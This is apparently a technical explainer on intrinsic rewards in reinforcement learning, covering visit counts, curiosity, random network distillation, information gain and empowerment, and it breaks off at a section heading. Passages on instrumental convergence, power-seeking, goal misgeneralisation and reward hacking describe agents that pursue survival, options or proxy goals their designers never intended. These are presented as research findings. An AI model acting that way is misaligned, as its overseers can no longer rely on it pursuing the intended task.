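# Curiosity, Novelty Bonuses and Empowerment as Training Objectives

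## What is an intrinsic reward, and what is the domain of a goal?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much as it can of a numerical signal, the reward. Designers usually use an extrinsic reward, which is tied to a task, such as points in a game or distance covered by a robot. An intrinsic reward is one that the training program computes from the agent's own experience, its learned model of the world, or what it is able to do. Researchers have built intrinsic rewards for visiting new places, being surprised, learning, and having control over what happens next. Most of this work treats them as aids to exploration. But training on any reward shapes behaviour and may leave the agent with goals that its designers never wrote down, so it also matters what behaviour these rewards encourage apart from their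 use in exploration.

### One small maze

An agent is in a maze of twelve rooms. Eleven of them form a single winding passage from room 1, the start, to room 11, the exit. The twelfth is a pit that opens off room 1. The agent has buttons for north, south, east and west. Pressing one moves it into the next room if there is a door in that direction, and otherwise leaves it where it is. If it falls into the pit, it keeps pressing buttons, but they no longer move it. An episode, meaning one run through the maze, lasts ten presses, after which the agent starts again in room 1. Reaching the exit earns a reward of 1, and everything else earns 0.

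The maze is the environment. At each step the agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. The state is everything about the environment that affects what can happen next, which here is mainly the room the agent is in. The observation is what the agent's sensors detect. If every room has its own colour, the colour identifies the room, so the observation is equivalent to the state. But if rooms 4 and 7 are both grey, the agent can't tell them apart by colour. Murphy (2025) calls this perceptual aliasing in *Reinforcement Learning*, an overview of the field. An agent in this situation does better to choose its actions using its history, the full sequence of actions and observations so far. The rule an agent uses to choose actions is its policy.

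Most of the theory assumes a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the agent can observe the state, and the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action.

The agent's aim is to maximise its return, the sum of its rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the highest return an agent can expect is 1 from room 10, which is one press from the exit. It is 0.9 from room 9 and 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, from room 1, which is ten presses away. A state's value is the expected return from that state, and an agent that always moves toward higher values goes straight to the exit.

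### Why the exit alone gives a beginner nothing to learn from

An untrained agent has no learned values to follow, so it presses at random. Of the 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences of ten presses, exactly one leads from room 1 to the exit. The chance of earning the reward at least once in a thousand episodes is about one in a thousand. Adding one room to the passage and one press to the sequence divides that chance by about four.

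Until the first success, the failed episodes don't help either. A standard learning rule, temporal-difference learning, corrects the value V of a room s after each press:

V(s) ← V(s) + η[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the room the agent is now in, and η is a small step size. If all values start at zero, the bracket is zero and no value changes as long as r is zero. The first success changes only the value of room 10. Room 9 gains value the next time the agent steps from it into room 10, whether or not that episode ends in success. Room 8 gains value when the agent later steps from it into room 9, and so on back to room 1. Other versions of the rule pass credit back faster, but they also require a first success.

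This is the problem of sparse reward, and it also occurs outside toy mazes. *Surprise-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) cites earlier tests in which agents had to discover complex movements before receiving any reward, and every algorithm scored no better than random play.

An intrinsic reward fills the silence. The usual recipe adds it to the task reward with a weight β:

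r = r_extrinsic + β · r_intrinsic

Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, note that the designer can let the weight decay over time. Suppose the training program counts visits to each room over the whole of training and gives a bonus that shrinks as the count grows. The first press that happens to lead into room 2 now brings a bonus, so the value of that press rises and the agent makes it more often. Soon the bonus for room 2 has shrunk, and room 3, which the agent has hardly seen, offers a larger one. The room with the largest bonus keeps moving down the passage until it is the exit, where the extrinsic reward takes over. For a while the bonus also draws the agent into the pit, because it depends on how new a room is and not on whether going there is useful.

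Four intrinsic rewards matter most for what follows. A count-based bonus shrinks each time the agent revisits a state, typically as one over the square root of the visit count. Prediction-error curiosity is the error in the agent's learned model when it predicts what the agent will observe next. Information gain is the change in the agent's beliefs about how the environment works, measured in bits. Empowerment is the largest amount of information that the agent's next actions can carry into its future observations or states, so it is zero in the pit, where no press makes any difference. None of these is quite curiosity in the everyday sense of wanting to know one particular thing. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (Ady, Shariff and colleagues, 2022) describes that kind of curiosity as ending once the answer is found.

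In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) tested 24 intrinsic rewards in the same way. An agent explored using only the intrinsic reward, and its experience was used to train a model of the environment. A separate policy practised the task inside that model and was then tested in the real environment. On 25 control tasks with simulated bodies, many of the rewards led to scores as good as those of agents that had trained on the task itself. In Craftax, a game of gathering and crafting that the agents saw only as images, the best reward reached 51%, and many rewards for wide coverage or for control did no better than random exploration. Intrinsic reward can therefore replace task reward during exploration, but how well it does so depends a good deal on the reward and the environment.

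The distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic motivation comes from psychology, and it is less clear-cut than the two words suggest. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2022) takes an example from that field in which one pupil does mathematics homework out of interest and a classmate does it for the grade. Only the first is intrinsically motivated. The paper classes the search for food as extrinsic, even though hunger is internal to the body. It also describes an extrinsic reward as a fixed function of the environment, which the agent's earlier experience does not alter. Empowerment does not fit this description of the contrast well, because in a maze whose doors never change, a room has the same empowerment on the first visit as on the hundredth. It still counts as intrinsic because the score comes from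 the agent's abilities and not from success at an outside task.

### Three things a goal can rank

A goal ranks outcomes, and the kind of thing it ranks is its domain. The simplest domain is states. For example, the goal "be in room 7" is met whenever the agent is in room 7, however it got there.

The goal "have seen every room on the passage in this episode" ranks observation histories, the sequences of things observed. Two agents may both be in room 7 when only one has been to room 8 and come back, and the ranking has to depend on that difference.

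The third domain is the set of action-observation histories, which Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, write as strings of pairs, (a₁, o₁), …, (aₜ, oₜ). A goal over this domain can depend on the agent's own actions, as in "press north, then west, then north again". If walls block the agent to the north and west, it sees the same colour throughout whether it follows this sequence or presses west three times, so no ranking of observations can capture the goal.

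A goal defined on one domain can also be defined on a broader one. For example, "have seen every room" can be treated as a ranking of action-observation histories that ignores which buttons the agent pressed. A designer can always make the past part of the state, for instance by having the agent chalk a mark in every room it enters. The domain of a goal therefore depends on how the environment is described, and anyone whose argument relies on the domain should specify which description they are using.

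It matters because of instrumental convergence, the claim that many different goals make the same means useful, such as survival, resources and control. Avoiding the pit helps an agent whether it wants to reach the exit, be in room 7 or see the whole passage. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) gives a similar example from Atari games, where staying alive helps an agent both finish the game and satisfy curiosity. The claim covers a wide range of goals but not all of them, since an agent whose goal is to sit in the pit has no reason to stay out. It also doesn't require the agent to have a drive for survival, only a goal that survival helps it achieve. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) similarly formalises power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals.

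How strong the pull towards survival is depends on what the goals range over. If the first press drops the agent into the pit, it can reach only one state for the rest of the episode and see only one sequence of observations, nine of darkness. If the first press leads to room 2 instead, the agent can still finish in any of the twelve rooms and see more than eleven thousand different sequences of colours. A goal picked at random over either final states or observation sequences will therefore seldom favour the pit. But the agent can keep pressing buttons in the dark, so 4⁹ = 262,144 sequences of presses remain in both cases. If goals range over action-observation histories, with no further restriction, falling into the pit doesn't reduce the number of histories that a goal might rank highly, and the general reason for avoiding it disappears. It is therefore worth specifying the domain of an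 intrinsic reward. A novelty bonus depends on what the agent has already seen, while empowerment depends on what it can still do from its current state, so the two probably relate to survival differently.

### Reward, optimum and learned goal

The reward used in training, the behaviour that would maximise it, and the goal the trained agent ends up with are three different things. People often conflate them by saying that an agent "wants" its reward.

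The reward is a formula in the training program, and it does not determine the best behaviour until someone adds a rule for summing it. If the maze had no limit on presses, an agent with γ = 0.9 would go to the exit as quickly as it could, while one with γ = 1 could take as long as it liked to get there without losing any reward. Viteri and his co-authors treat each way of adding up rewards as a separate objective. They derive the maximising policies mathematically and state that their results are not about what a learning algorithm would find. Such proofs show which behaviour a reward favours, but a real agent may fall short of that optimum, and the beginner in the maze does about as badly as possible.

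The goal a network learns can differ from the reward used to train it. In policy-gradient methods, a common family of training algorithms, the reward helps determine how much each update raises or lowers the probabilities of the actions just taken. This process doesn't require the trained network to represent the reward. The network can come to pursue anything that led to the same actions during training. If the exit is always the only green room, "reach the exit" and "reach the green room" earn identical rewards, so training cannot distinguish them. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states more generally that training is ambiguous between two goals when the same policies are optimal for both in every training situation.

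In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to find cheese in randomly generated mazes, with the cheese always in the upper right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the agent ignored it and navigated competently to the corner. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent's skills carry over to a new setting but the intended goal does not. In reward hacking, by contrast, the agent does well on a training reward that is itself a poor stand-in for what the designers care about.

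Another of their experiments is more relevant to intrinsic rewards. The agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and keys were scarce in training. In tests with twice as many keys as chests, it routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, though the spare keys were worthless and fetching them took time. The agent seemed to have learned to pursue keys as an end, although they were useful only as a means. An agent could likewise come to treat keeping its options open as an end.

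These cheese-seeking networks may not have a single goal. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) ran one of them through about 5,000 new mazes and found that it went to the cheese in some and the corner in others. Using three distances to the cheese, they could predict which it would go to with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing cheese. They also found eleven channels in the network that track the cheese's location, and they could often redirect the agent by changing a single activation in one of them.

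An agent can also keep pursuing a goal after the reward that produced it is gone. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, most of them on one target and then on another. Preferences from the first stage persisted through the second, even for features that the new target lacked. A curiosity bonus that fades out halfway through training might have a similar lasting effect, but this is a guess, since these agents had no curiosity bonus.

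## How do novelty, surprise and learning become a reward?

The lasting effects a curiosity bonus could have on a trained agent depend on what the bonus rewarded. Rewards for novelty, surprise and learning can send an agent to opposite halves of the same environment, even though the three terms sound nearly synonymous.

### Counting visits

A count-based bonus needs only a table. Each time the agent enters a state s, at any point in training, the program adds one to the count N(s) and pays

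β / √N(s)

where β sets the size of the bonus. With β = 1, the first visit to a room pays 1, the fourth pays 0.5 and the hundredth pays 0.1.

The square root comes from statistics. If someone averages N noisy measurements, the typical error of the average shrinks as 1/√N, so the bonus is roughly proportional to how wrong the agent's estimates could still be. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, describe how Strehl and Littman used this in 2008. Their algorithm counts each action in each state separately and adds the bonus to the action's estimated value:

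V(s) = max over a of [R̂(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] + β/√N(s, a)]

Here R̂ is the average reward observed for action a in state s, and E is the average over the next states seen so far. The agent rates a rarely tried action higher than the data indicate, by about the data's margin of error. This accounts for uncertainty about both the reward and the next state. In small environments, it also makes it possible to prove a limit on how far the agent falls short of the best policy.

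A table of counts doesn't work in large environments. In *VIME*, Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016) give the example of a simulated walking robot whose state and action together consist of 26 numbers. Even if the program sorts each number into only ten bins, the table needs 10²⁶ entries. A table also fails for an agent that sees through a camera, because the agent may never receive exactly the same image twice. Every count would then be 1, and every state would look equally new.

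### Pseudo-counts

Bellemare and colleagues replaced the table with a density model, which uses past observations to assign a probability to every possible observation. Let ρ be the probability of an observation x just before the agent sees it, and ρ′ its probability after the model has learned from that one sighting. The probability rises sharply if x is new but hardly changes if x is familiar, so the size of the increase can stand in for a count.

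Suppose the model behaves like a tally in which x has turned up N̂ times among n̂ observations. One more sighting adds one to both numbers:

ρ = N̂ / n̂  and  ρ′ = (N̂ + 1) / (n̂ + 1)

Putting N̂ = ρn̂ into the second equation gives ρn̂ + 1 = ρ′n̂ + ρ′, so n̂ = (1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ). Multiplying by ρ gives the pseudo-count:

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If a sighting raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.03, then n̂ = 0.97/0.01 = 97 and the pseudo-count N̂ = 0.02 × 97, or about 1.9. These are the probabilities we would expect if x had appeared about twice in 97 observations, even if the agent has never received exactly that image before. If the probability had risen only to 0.0201, the pseudo-count would be about 196. If the model records how often each observation has occurred, the pseudo-count equals the ordinary count.

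Bellemare and colleagues checked this on Freeway, an Atari game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. A scripted player alternated between waiting at the bottom for 250,000 frames and walking upwards for 250,000. The pseudo-count for reaching the top was almost zero at the first crossing and then grew roughly in line with the real number of crossings. It also rose slightly while the chicken was waiting, because the two scenes share features. But the pseudo-counts were only a fraction of the real counts, which were 1,285 for the top and about 140,000 for the start.

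"Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation" (2016) added a bonus of 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01) to the reward, where N̂ is the pseudo-count, an estimate of how often the agent has seen an image. The bonus is 0.5 for a new image and about 0.036 at a pseudo-count of 1.9. This was a large advance at the time in playing Montezuma's Revenge, a game where most earlier agents had scored close to zero.

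### Prediction error and the Intrinsic Curiosity Module

Prediction-error curiosity needs no counts. If the model f predicts the next state s′ from the current state and action, the reward is typically its squared error:

r = ‖f(s, a) − s′‖²

As the model learns a region, its error there falls, and the agent earns more by moving on.

With camera images, this formula rewards the agent for watching things that don't matter to it. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of leaves moving in a breeze. No model can predict the position of every leaf, so the error stays high and the agent keeps watching. Pathak and colleagues wanted a reward that responds only to things the agent controls and things that can affect it, such as another vehicle.

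Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module works on a compressed description of the image. At each step:

1. An encoder network turns the image before the action and the image after it into two lists of 288 numbers, φ(s) and φ(s′).
2. An inverse model receives both lists and guesses which action the agent took. Its mistakes train the encoder, which therefore learns to keep whatever helps to identify the action.
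3. A forward model receives φ(s) and the action, and predicts φ(s′).
4. The reward is the forward model's squared error, multiplied by a constant.
5. The same error trains the forward model, so a similar step will pay less next time.

Swaying leaves don't help predict which button the agent pressed, so the encoder isn't trained to record them. In the test, the agent had to find a vest in a nine-room map built on the game Doom, at least 270 steps from its starting point, with white noise covering 40% of every image. The agent with the module got a perfect score. An agent whose model predicted raw pixels did much worse, though it had solved the same task without noise.

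The inverse model is a rough filter, though. It trains the encoder to keep information about what the agent controls, but doesn't directly train it to keep information about important things the agent can't immediately affect, such as an approaching vehicle. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) lists this as a possible weakness. It also reports that an encoder with fixed random weights often works about as well as a trained one, probably because the forward model then has a target that doesn't change.

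### The noisy-TV problem

Randomness that the agent can switch on is harder to filter out. If the maze contains a television and a button that changes the channel at random, the model can't learn which channel will come up next, so each press brings another large error and another reward. Surprise-seeking agents are drawn to randomness that never becomes predictable, which is known as the noisy-TV problem. A better model does not solve it, because even with perfect knowledge of the probabilities, the average surprise equals the entropy of the outcome, a measure of how unpredictable it is. An agent that maximises surprise therefore looks for the most random event it can find.

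Burda and colleagues had not seen the problem in their game experiments, so they built an environment to test it. The agent started in one room of a nine-room 3D maze and earned a reward of 1 for reaching the room farthest away. With this reward alone, the agent did not find the goal in any trial. With a prediction-error bonus added, it usually learned to reach the goal every time. Then they put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically with both inverse-model features and random features, though some agents did reach the goal consistently after much longer training.

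The inverse-model features probably failed here because the agent controlled the noise. Changing the channel changes the picture, so the picture helps to identify the action and the encoder keeps it. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) tested this kind of noise in Mountain Car, where a car has to build up speed to get out of a valley. They divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 regions and counted how many the agent visited during training. With inverse-model curiosity, it visited 90.9% of them. When they added an action that froze the car and replaced its observation with random numbers, the figure fell to 12.8%.

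Burda and colleagues point out that a weak learning algorithm, a model that is too simple or missing information can cause the same distraction without any randomness. Suppose the way onward from both grey rooms in the maze is east, from 4 to 5 and from 7 to 8. A model that is given only the current colour can't predict whether the colour of room 5 or room 8 comes next, however long it trains, so going east from a grey room keeps producing errors even though nothing in the maze is random.

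### Random network distillation

Three of the same researchers also tried changing what the model predicts. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) introduced random network distillation, or RND, in which the program creates a target network with random weights before training and never changes it. This network turns any observation into a list of numbers with no particular meaning. A second network, the predictor, predicts that list from the same observation. The squared difference between the two lists is the bonus. The program then trains the predictor on that observation, which reduces the difference for it and for similar observations.

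The error can measure novelty without predicting the future because neural networks usually do better on inputs that resemble their training data. Burda and colleagues showed this by training predictors on images of handwritten zeros mixed with one other digit, keeping the total number of images fixed, and then testing them on new images of the other digit. The more examples of that digit the training mixture contained, the smaller the error was. In principle, an ideal learner could work out the target network exactly and match it on images it had never seen, which would remove the novelty bonus, but ordinary training did not do this in the test.

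"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" lists four causes of prediction error: too little data, randomness in the answer, a model that lacks the information or capacity to represent the answer, and a training process that fails to find the best available model. Only the first indicates novelty. Random network distillation (RND) removes the randomness because its fixed target network always gives the same answer for the same observation. It also removes the capacity problem if the predictor is at least as large as the target.

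But the input can still be random. A television showing static gives the predictor a different image at every step, and each one may count as new. In Hou and colleagues' Mountain Car test, an RND agent visited 45.5% of the regions without the noisy action and 28.0% with it, a smaller drop than with inverse-model curiosity.

### Learning progress

An agent that earned its reward for getting better at prediction would have no reason to keep watching static. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, recounts how he came to this idea. His curious agents of 1990 earned reward for prediction error, on the optimistic assumption that a model will improve wherever its error is high. In 1991 he switched to rewarding the improvement itself. If e is the model's error on some event before it learns from a new observation and e′ is its error on the same event afterwards, learning progress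 is

r = e − e′

A reward for improving predictions favours whatever the model can't yet predict but is able to learn. An agent in a dark room soon predicts everything perfectly, so it has nothing left to learn and stops earning reward. An agent in front of white noise also earns nothing, because its predictions never improve.

Learning progress is hard to measure. The obvious method is to compare the model's error on one observation before and after updating the model on it. But a model can memorise a particular screen of static, which reduces its error on that screen without helping it predict the next. A single observation is also a poor guide to average error. In 2017 Pathak and colleagues wrote that nobody knew a computationally feasible way to measure learning progress, and a year later the RND team wrote that existing methods needed too much computation to scale up.

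More recent work avoids this with a second network that learns how large the errors usually are. In Hou and colleagues' version, this network estimates the error the previous version of the model would have made on the current kind of step, and the reward is that estimate minus the current model's actual error. For pure noise the two are about equal, so the reward averages near zero. They tested it in a 3D maze with 2,176 places to visit, once without noise, once with a wall of flickering pixels, and once with an idle action that brought up a random photograph. Their agent visited 1,348 places on average across the three versions, about 95 more than the next best method. In the maze without noise, a method that rewards distance from places already seen in the same episode did slightly better.

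Under the assumptions of Hou and colleagues' theorem, their reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain and is zero exactly when the gain is zero. They claim to have proved that the reward rises and falls with information gain, but the theorem doesn't establish that a larger reward always goes with a larger gain.

Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, start from a broader aim, which is to reduce the model's total error over every step the agent has taken during training. Computing this directly would mean testing the model on its whole history after each update. However, most of the sum cancels. Suppose the model's error on some step is 5 when the agent first takes it, and later updates bring it down to 3, then 2, then 1. The improvements are 2, 1 and 1, which add up to 5 − 1, the first error minus the last. If later improvements count as much as early ones, the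 program can therefore pay for each step once:

r = current error − error that will remain at the end of training

The noise floor is the error that remains however long the program trains. Its value isn't known in advance, so a second network, the critic, learns to estimate it. Setting the floor to zero gives Schmidhuber's 1990 reward, and setting it to the error just after one update gives his 1991 reward.

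They compared these rewards on a grid of 900 cells, each with a display of 200 black or white pixels. Each cell in one half of the grid had a fixed pattern, while each cell in the other half showed a new random pattern on every visit. The agent started on the border between the halves and moved for 35,000 steps while a model learned to predict the displays. The table gives the model's final error on the learnable half, averaged over five runs.

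| What the agent earned reward for | Final error |
|---|---|
| Raw prediction error | 7.11 |
| RND, applied to the display | 6.84 |
| Low visit counts | 5.59 |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 |
| Nothing (random moves) | 2.35 |
| RND, applied to the agent's position | 2.22 |
| Error above the critic's estimate of the floor | 1.86 |
| Error above the true floor | 1.74 |

A model that predicts "half black, half white" for every pixel has an error of 7.07. The agent that pursued raw prediction error spent nearly all its time among the random displays, and its model ended up no better than this on the learnable displays. The two RND results differ so much because a position becomes familiar, while a random display is new every time. The agent that pursued one-step learning progress avoided the worst failure but still did worse than moving at random. The critic came within 5% of the true floor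 for the random cells after 400 steps, and its agent spent 71% of the last 5,000 steps in the learnable half.

Random movement works unusually well in this grid because the grid has no walls and the agent starts next to the learnable half. Bhaskara and Wang have not yet tested their method on camera images or large environments.

### Compression progress

Schmidhuber's more general proposal is to reward compression progress. The agent stores its entire history and keeps looking for shorter ways to encode it. The reward is the number of bits saved when the compressor improves:

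r = length of the history under the old compressor − length under the new one

Suppose the agent has watched a lamp alternate between red and green for 1,000 steps. A compressor that treats each colour as a coin flip needs 1,000 bits to store the record. Once it discovers the alternation, it can store a short rule and the number of steps instead, using perhaps 50 bits. The agent's reward is the saving of about 950 bits, and it gets almost no further reward from watching the lamp. If the reward counted only the bits saved on the latest colour, the same discovery would bring one bit.

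What counts as progress depends on the compressor. The digits of π look random to a program that only tracks how often each digit follows another, although a short program can generate all of them. An agent with the weaker compressor would get no more reward from π than from random noise.

Schmidhuber applies the idea to science, art and jokes as well as to machines. He assumes that explaining the past is worthwhile, and says he is leaving aside the possibility that curiosity does harm.

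### Information gain and the coin

Learning progress measures a change in the model's errors. Information gain measures the change in the agent's beliefs directly. The agent spreads its belief over many possible accounts of how the environment works, and each account has its own setting θ of the model's parameters. After taking action a and observing s′, it revises these beliefs, and the reward is the distance from the old ones to the new ones:

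r = D_KL[p(θ | history, a, s′) ‖ p(θ | history)]

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probability of each θ, weighted by the new probabilities. It is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2, and it is zero only when the observation leaves the beliefs unchanged. The history here is everything since the start of training. Schmidhuber dates his first use of such a reward to 1995.

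A fair coin shows how this differs from surprise. The agent does not know the coin's bias θ, the probability of heads. It starts with a uniform prior, so it considers every value of θ between 0 and 1 equally likely.

Before the first flip the agent expects heads with probability ½, so either result is 1 bit surprising. To find how much it can expect to learn, we can use a formula that Caron and colleagues apply to exploration:

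expected information gain = uncertainty about the result − average uncertainty that would remain if θ were known

Suppose an agent is about to flip a coin whose bias it doesn't know, and all biases are equally likely. Its uncertainty about the result is 1 bit. If it knew the bias, its uncertainty would be near zero for some coins and near 1 bit for others, with an average of 1/(2 ln 2), or 0.72 bits. The difference, 0.28 bits, is the information about the bias that the agent expects to gain from the first flip. After 100 flips, half of them heads, the agent still expects heads with probability ½ and is still 1 bit surprised by each result. But it is now confident that the coin is nearly fair, so knowing the exact bias would still leave an average of 0.993 bits of uncertainty, and the expected gain from the next flip is only 0.007 bits.

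| Flips so far, half of them heads | Surprise at the next flip (bits) | Expected information gain (bits) | Count bonus, 1/√N̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.279 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.058 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.14 |

An agent rewarded for surprise can keep earning reward by flipping this coin forever, while one rewarded for information gain soon does better elsewhere. With a two-headed coin, surprise would fade along with information gain, falling to about 0.014 bits after 100 heads, so the two rewards diverge only when the outcomes are truly random.

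Exact belief updates are easy for a coin but usually impossible for a neural network, so VIME, by Houthooft and colleagues, approximates them. It uses a Bayesian neural network, in which each weight has a mean and a standard deviation instead of a single value. After each step, the program estimates how far the new observation would shift these numbers. The reward is the divergence between the old and shifted values, which has a simple formula, divided by a typical recent value to keep its scale steady.

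They also showed that compression progress is closely related to this reward. If the approximation were perfect, the improvement in compression would be the same divergence with the old and new beliefs swapped. They found no significant difference between the two versions in their experiments.

VIME was an early demonstration that information gain could guide agents in continuous control tasks, but a newer method soon outscored it. In 2017, Pathak and colleagues compared VIME with their curiosity module on the Doom task without noise and reported average scores of 46% for VIME and 100% for the module. The two agents used different learning algorithms, and the VIME figures came from another team, so the rewards may explain only part of the gap.

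### How counts and information gain are related

The pseudo-count formula gives the last column of the coin table. Before any flips, the uniform prior acts like having already seen one head and one tail, so the pseudo-count of heads is 1. After 50 heads in 100 flips, it is 51.

Bellemare and colleagues proved a general relation between these quantities, with a third in between. Prediction gain, or PG, is the rise in the logarithm of an observation's probability after one more sighting, log ρ′ − log ρ. Their theorem concerns a density model that averages many candidate models, weighted by how well each has predicted so far, where no candidate ever lowers the probability of something it has just seen. For such a model, information gain IG satisfies

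IG ≤ PG ≤ 1/N̂  and  PG ≤ 1/√N̂

The logarithms here are natural, so the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. After 100 coin flips, the information gain is 0.0049 nats, the prediction gain is 0.0097 nats, 1/N̂ is 0.0196 and 1/√N̂ is 0.14.

A count bonus of 1/√N̂ is therefore never smaller than the information gain, and it usually fades much more slowly. Over the first 100 flips of the coin, the count bonus falls to a seventh of its starting value, while information gain falls to about a fortieth. The slower fading is useful because a bonus that never exceeds some fixed multiple of 1/N can't guarantee nearly optimal behaviour after a reasonable amount of experience, as Kolter and Ng showed in 2009. By the theorem, information gain is such a bonus, so Bellemare and colleagues concluded that an agent relying on it explores too little to have that guarantee. The guarantee concerns the worst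 case, so such an agent may still explore well in practice.

The information gain in this theorem also differs from VIME's because it concerns beliefs about which observations turn up, rather than beliefs about what actions do. If an agent has stood in room 7 a thousand times without ever pressing north, a density model has little left to learn about how room 7 looks, but a model of the maze still can't predict what pressing north does there.

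Counting protects an agent from noise when the random outcomes repeat. The coin has only two results, so the count bonus fades even though the flips stay random. A screen of static almost never repeats, so an exact count of any one image stays at 1. A pseudo-count does better only if the density model learns to treat different screens of static as similar.

### Separating ignorance from noise

Researchers call uncertainty that more data would remove epistemic, and uncertainty that would remain anyway aleatoric. Expected information gain is the total uncertainty minus the aleatoric part, which leaves the epistemic part. The VIME paper did not prove that its bonus would shrink to zero as the agent learned. In 2025 Caron and colleagues proved this for exact information gain. They assume that the next state is some function of the current state and action plus random noise, that the agent's initial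 beliefs do not rule out the true function, and that its beliefs converge on that function as data accumulate. The information gain from a further step then tends to zero, however noisy the environment is. The values of states also return to what they would be for the task reward alone, so in the long run the bonus does not pull the agent away from its task. A bonus based on prediction error has no such guarantee when the environment is random.

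The decline can be slow. In one result, the guaranteed rate depends on how many inputs the function has and how smooth it is. For a moderately smooth function of four inputs, the gain is only guaranteed to shrink as n^(−1/4), where n is the number of observations, so reducing it tenfold may take ten thousand times as much data. An agent that chooses its observations well may do better.

In practice, researchers estimate information gain with an ensemble, a set of neural networks that learn separately from the same data. Each network predicts a range of possible next states, and the bonus is how much these predictions differ. The networks disagree where data are scarce. With enough data, they make the same prediction even if the outcome is random, because they all learn the same wide range of possible states, so the bonus is small.

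This was tested in Mountain Car with random disturbances. In one version the noise was even, and in the other it was stronger at high speed and near the bottom of the valley. Under a policy of random actions, the ensemble's disagreement fell towards zero in both versions, while prediction error and total uncertainty levelled off at higher values. An agent then planned up to 100 steps ahead inside the learned model and had 1,000 steps in the real environment. With uneven noise, it got out of the valley in 18 of 20 runs when it planned for information gain and in 8 when it planned for total uncertainty. With even noise, the figures were 17 for information gain and 10 for total uncertainty.

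The same bonus was much less effective without planning. In the version with even noise, an agent that received the information-gain bonus only after each step earned the same average return as one that moved at random, and neither reached the goal within the 1,000 steps.

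## How does empowerment measure control over the future?

Empowerment depends on what the agent's next actions could change, while the rewards for novelty, surprise and learning depend on what the agent has already encountered.

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in two 2005 papers, *Empowerment* and *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*. They wanted one measure that could guide any animal or robot without a designer picking a goal for it. Their examples of things worth having include money, high rank in a group of chimpanzees, and mobility (the number of available moves) in the board game Othello. Someone who doesn't yet know what to do can still improve their position by gaining more choices.

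### Actions as a message

Klyubin and colleagues used information theory, the mathematics of communication, to measure control. Counting the available actions would not work, because a hundred buttons that all do nothing give the agent no control. In information theory, a sender puts a message into a channel and a receiver gets a signal, possibly garbled. Here the message is the agent's next n actions, the channel is the environment, and the signal is what the agent's sensor reads after the last action. The more someone could work out about the agent's actions from that final reading alone, the more control the agent has.

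Mutual information measures this in bits. It is the average amount by which the reading reduces uncertainty about the actions. It depends on how the agent chooses its actions: if the agent always presses north, there is no uncertainty to reduce and the mutual information is zero. Channel capacity is the largest mutual information that any way of choosing the messages can achieve, so it depends only on the channel. Empowerment is the capacity of the channel from actions to sensor:

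E(s) = max over p(aⁿ) of I(Aⁿ; S′)

Here s is the current state, p(aⁿ) is the probability of choosing each sequence of n actions, and S′ is the sensor reading n steps later. The maximum describes what the agent could do from s, whether or not it behaves that way.

Mutual information can also be written from the receiver's side, as Murphy does:

I = H(S′) − H(S′ | Aⁿ)

H is entropy, so the formula gives the variety of the outcomes minus the part that remains unpredictable when the actions are known. Viteri and colleagues describe a display that shows one of two digits in one of two colours. The agent sets the digit by pressing one of two buttons, and the colour is random. If the agent presses each button half the time, the four possible displays are equally likely, so the display has 2 bits of entropy. Knowing which button was pressed leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the colour, so the agent's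 empowerment is 2 − 1 = 1 bit.

### Counting cells in a grid

Without randomness, the second term is zero, and empowerment is the logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can reach and tell apart. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of an infinite grid where the agent senses its position and, at each step, can move in one of four directions or stay put. In n steps it can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells. For n = 2 that is 13 cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 13, or 3.70 bits.

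Walls reduce empowerment. An agent beside a long wall can reach only 9 cells in two steps (3.17 bits), and one in a corner can reach only 6 (2.58 bits). An agent rewarded for empowerment would therefore move away from the corner.

The grid also shows why the definition takes a maximum. There are 25 sequences of two actions but only 13 possible final cells, and five of the sequences return the agent to its starting cell. If the agent picked sequences uniformly at random, it would end where it started a fifth of the time, and the mutual information would be 3.54 bits. The mutual information reaches its maximum of 3.70 bits only when the agent chooses sequences so that all 13 cells are equally likely.

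### Control that sometimes fails

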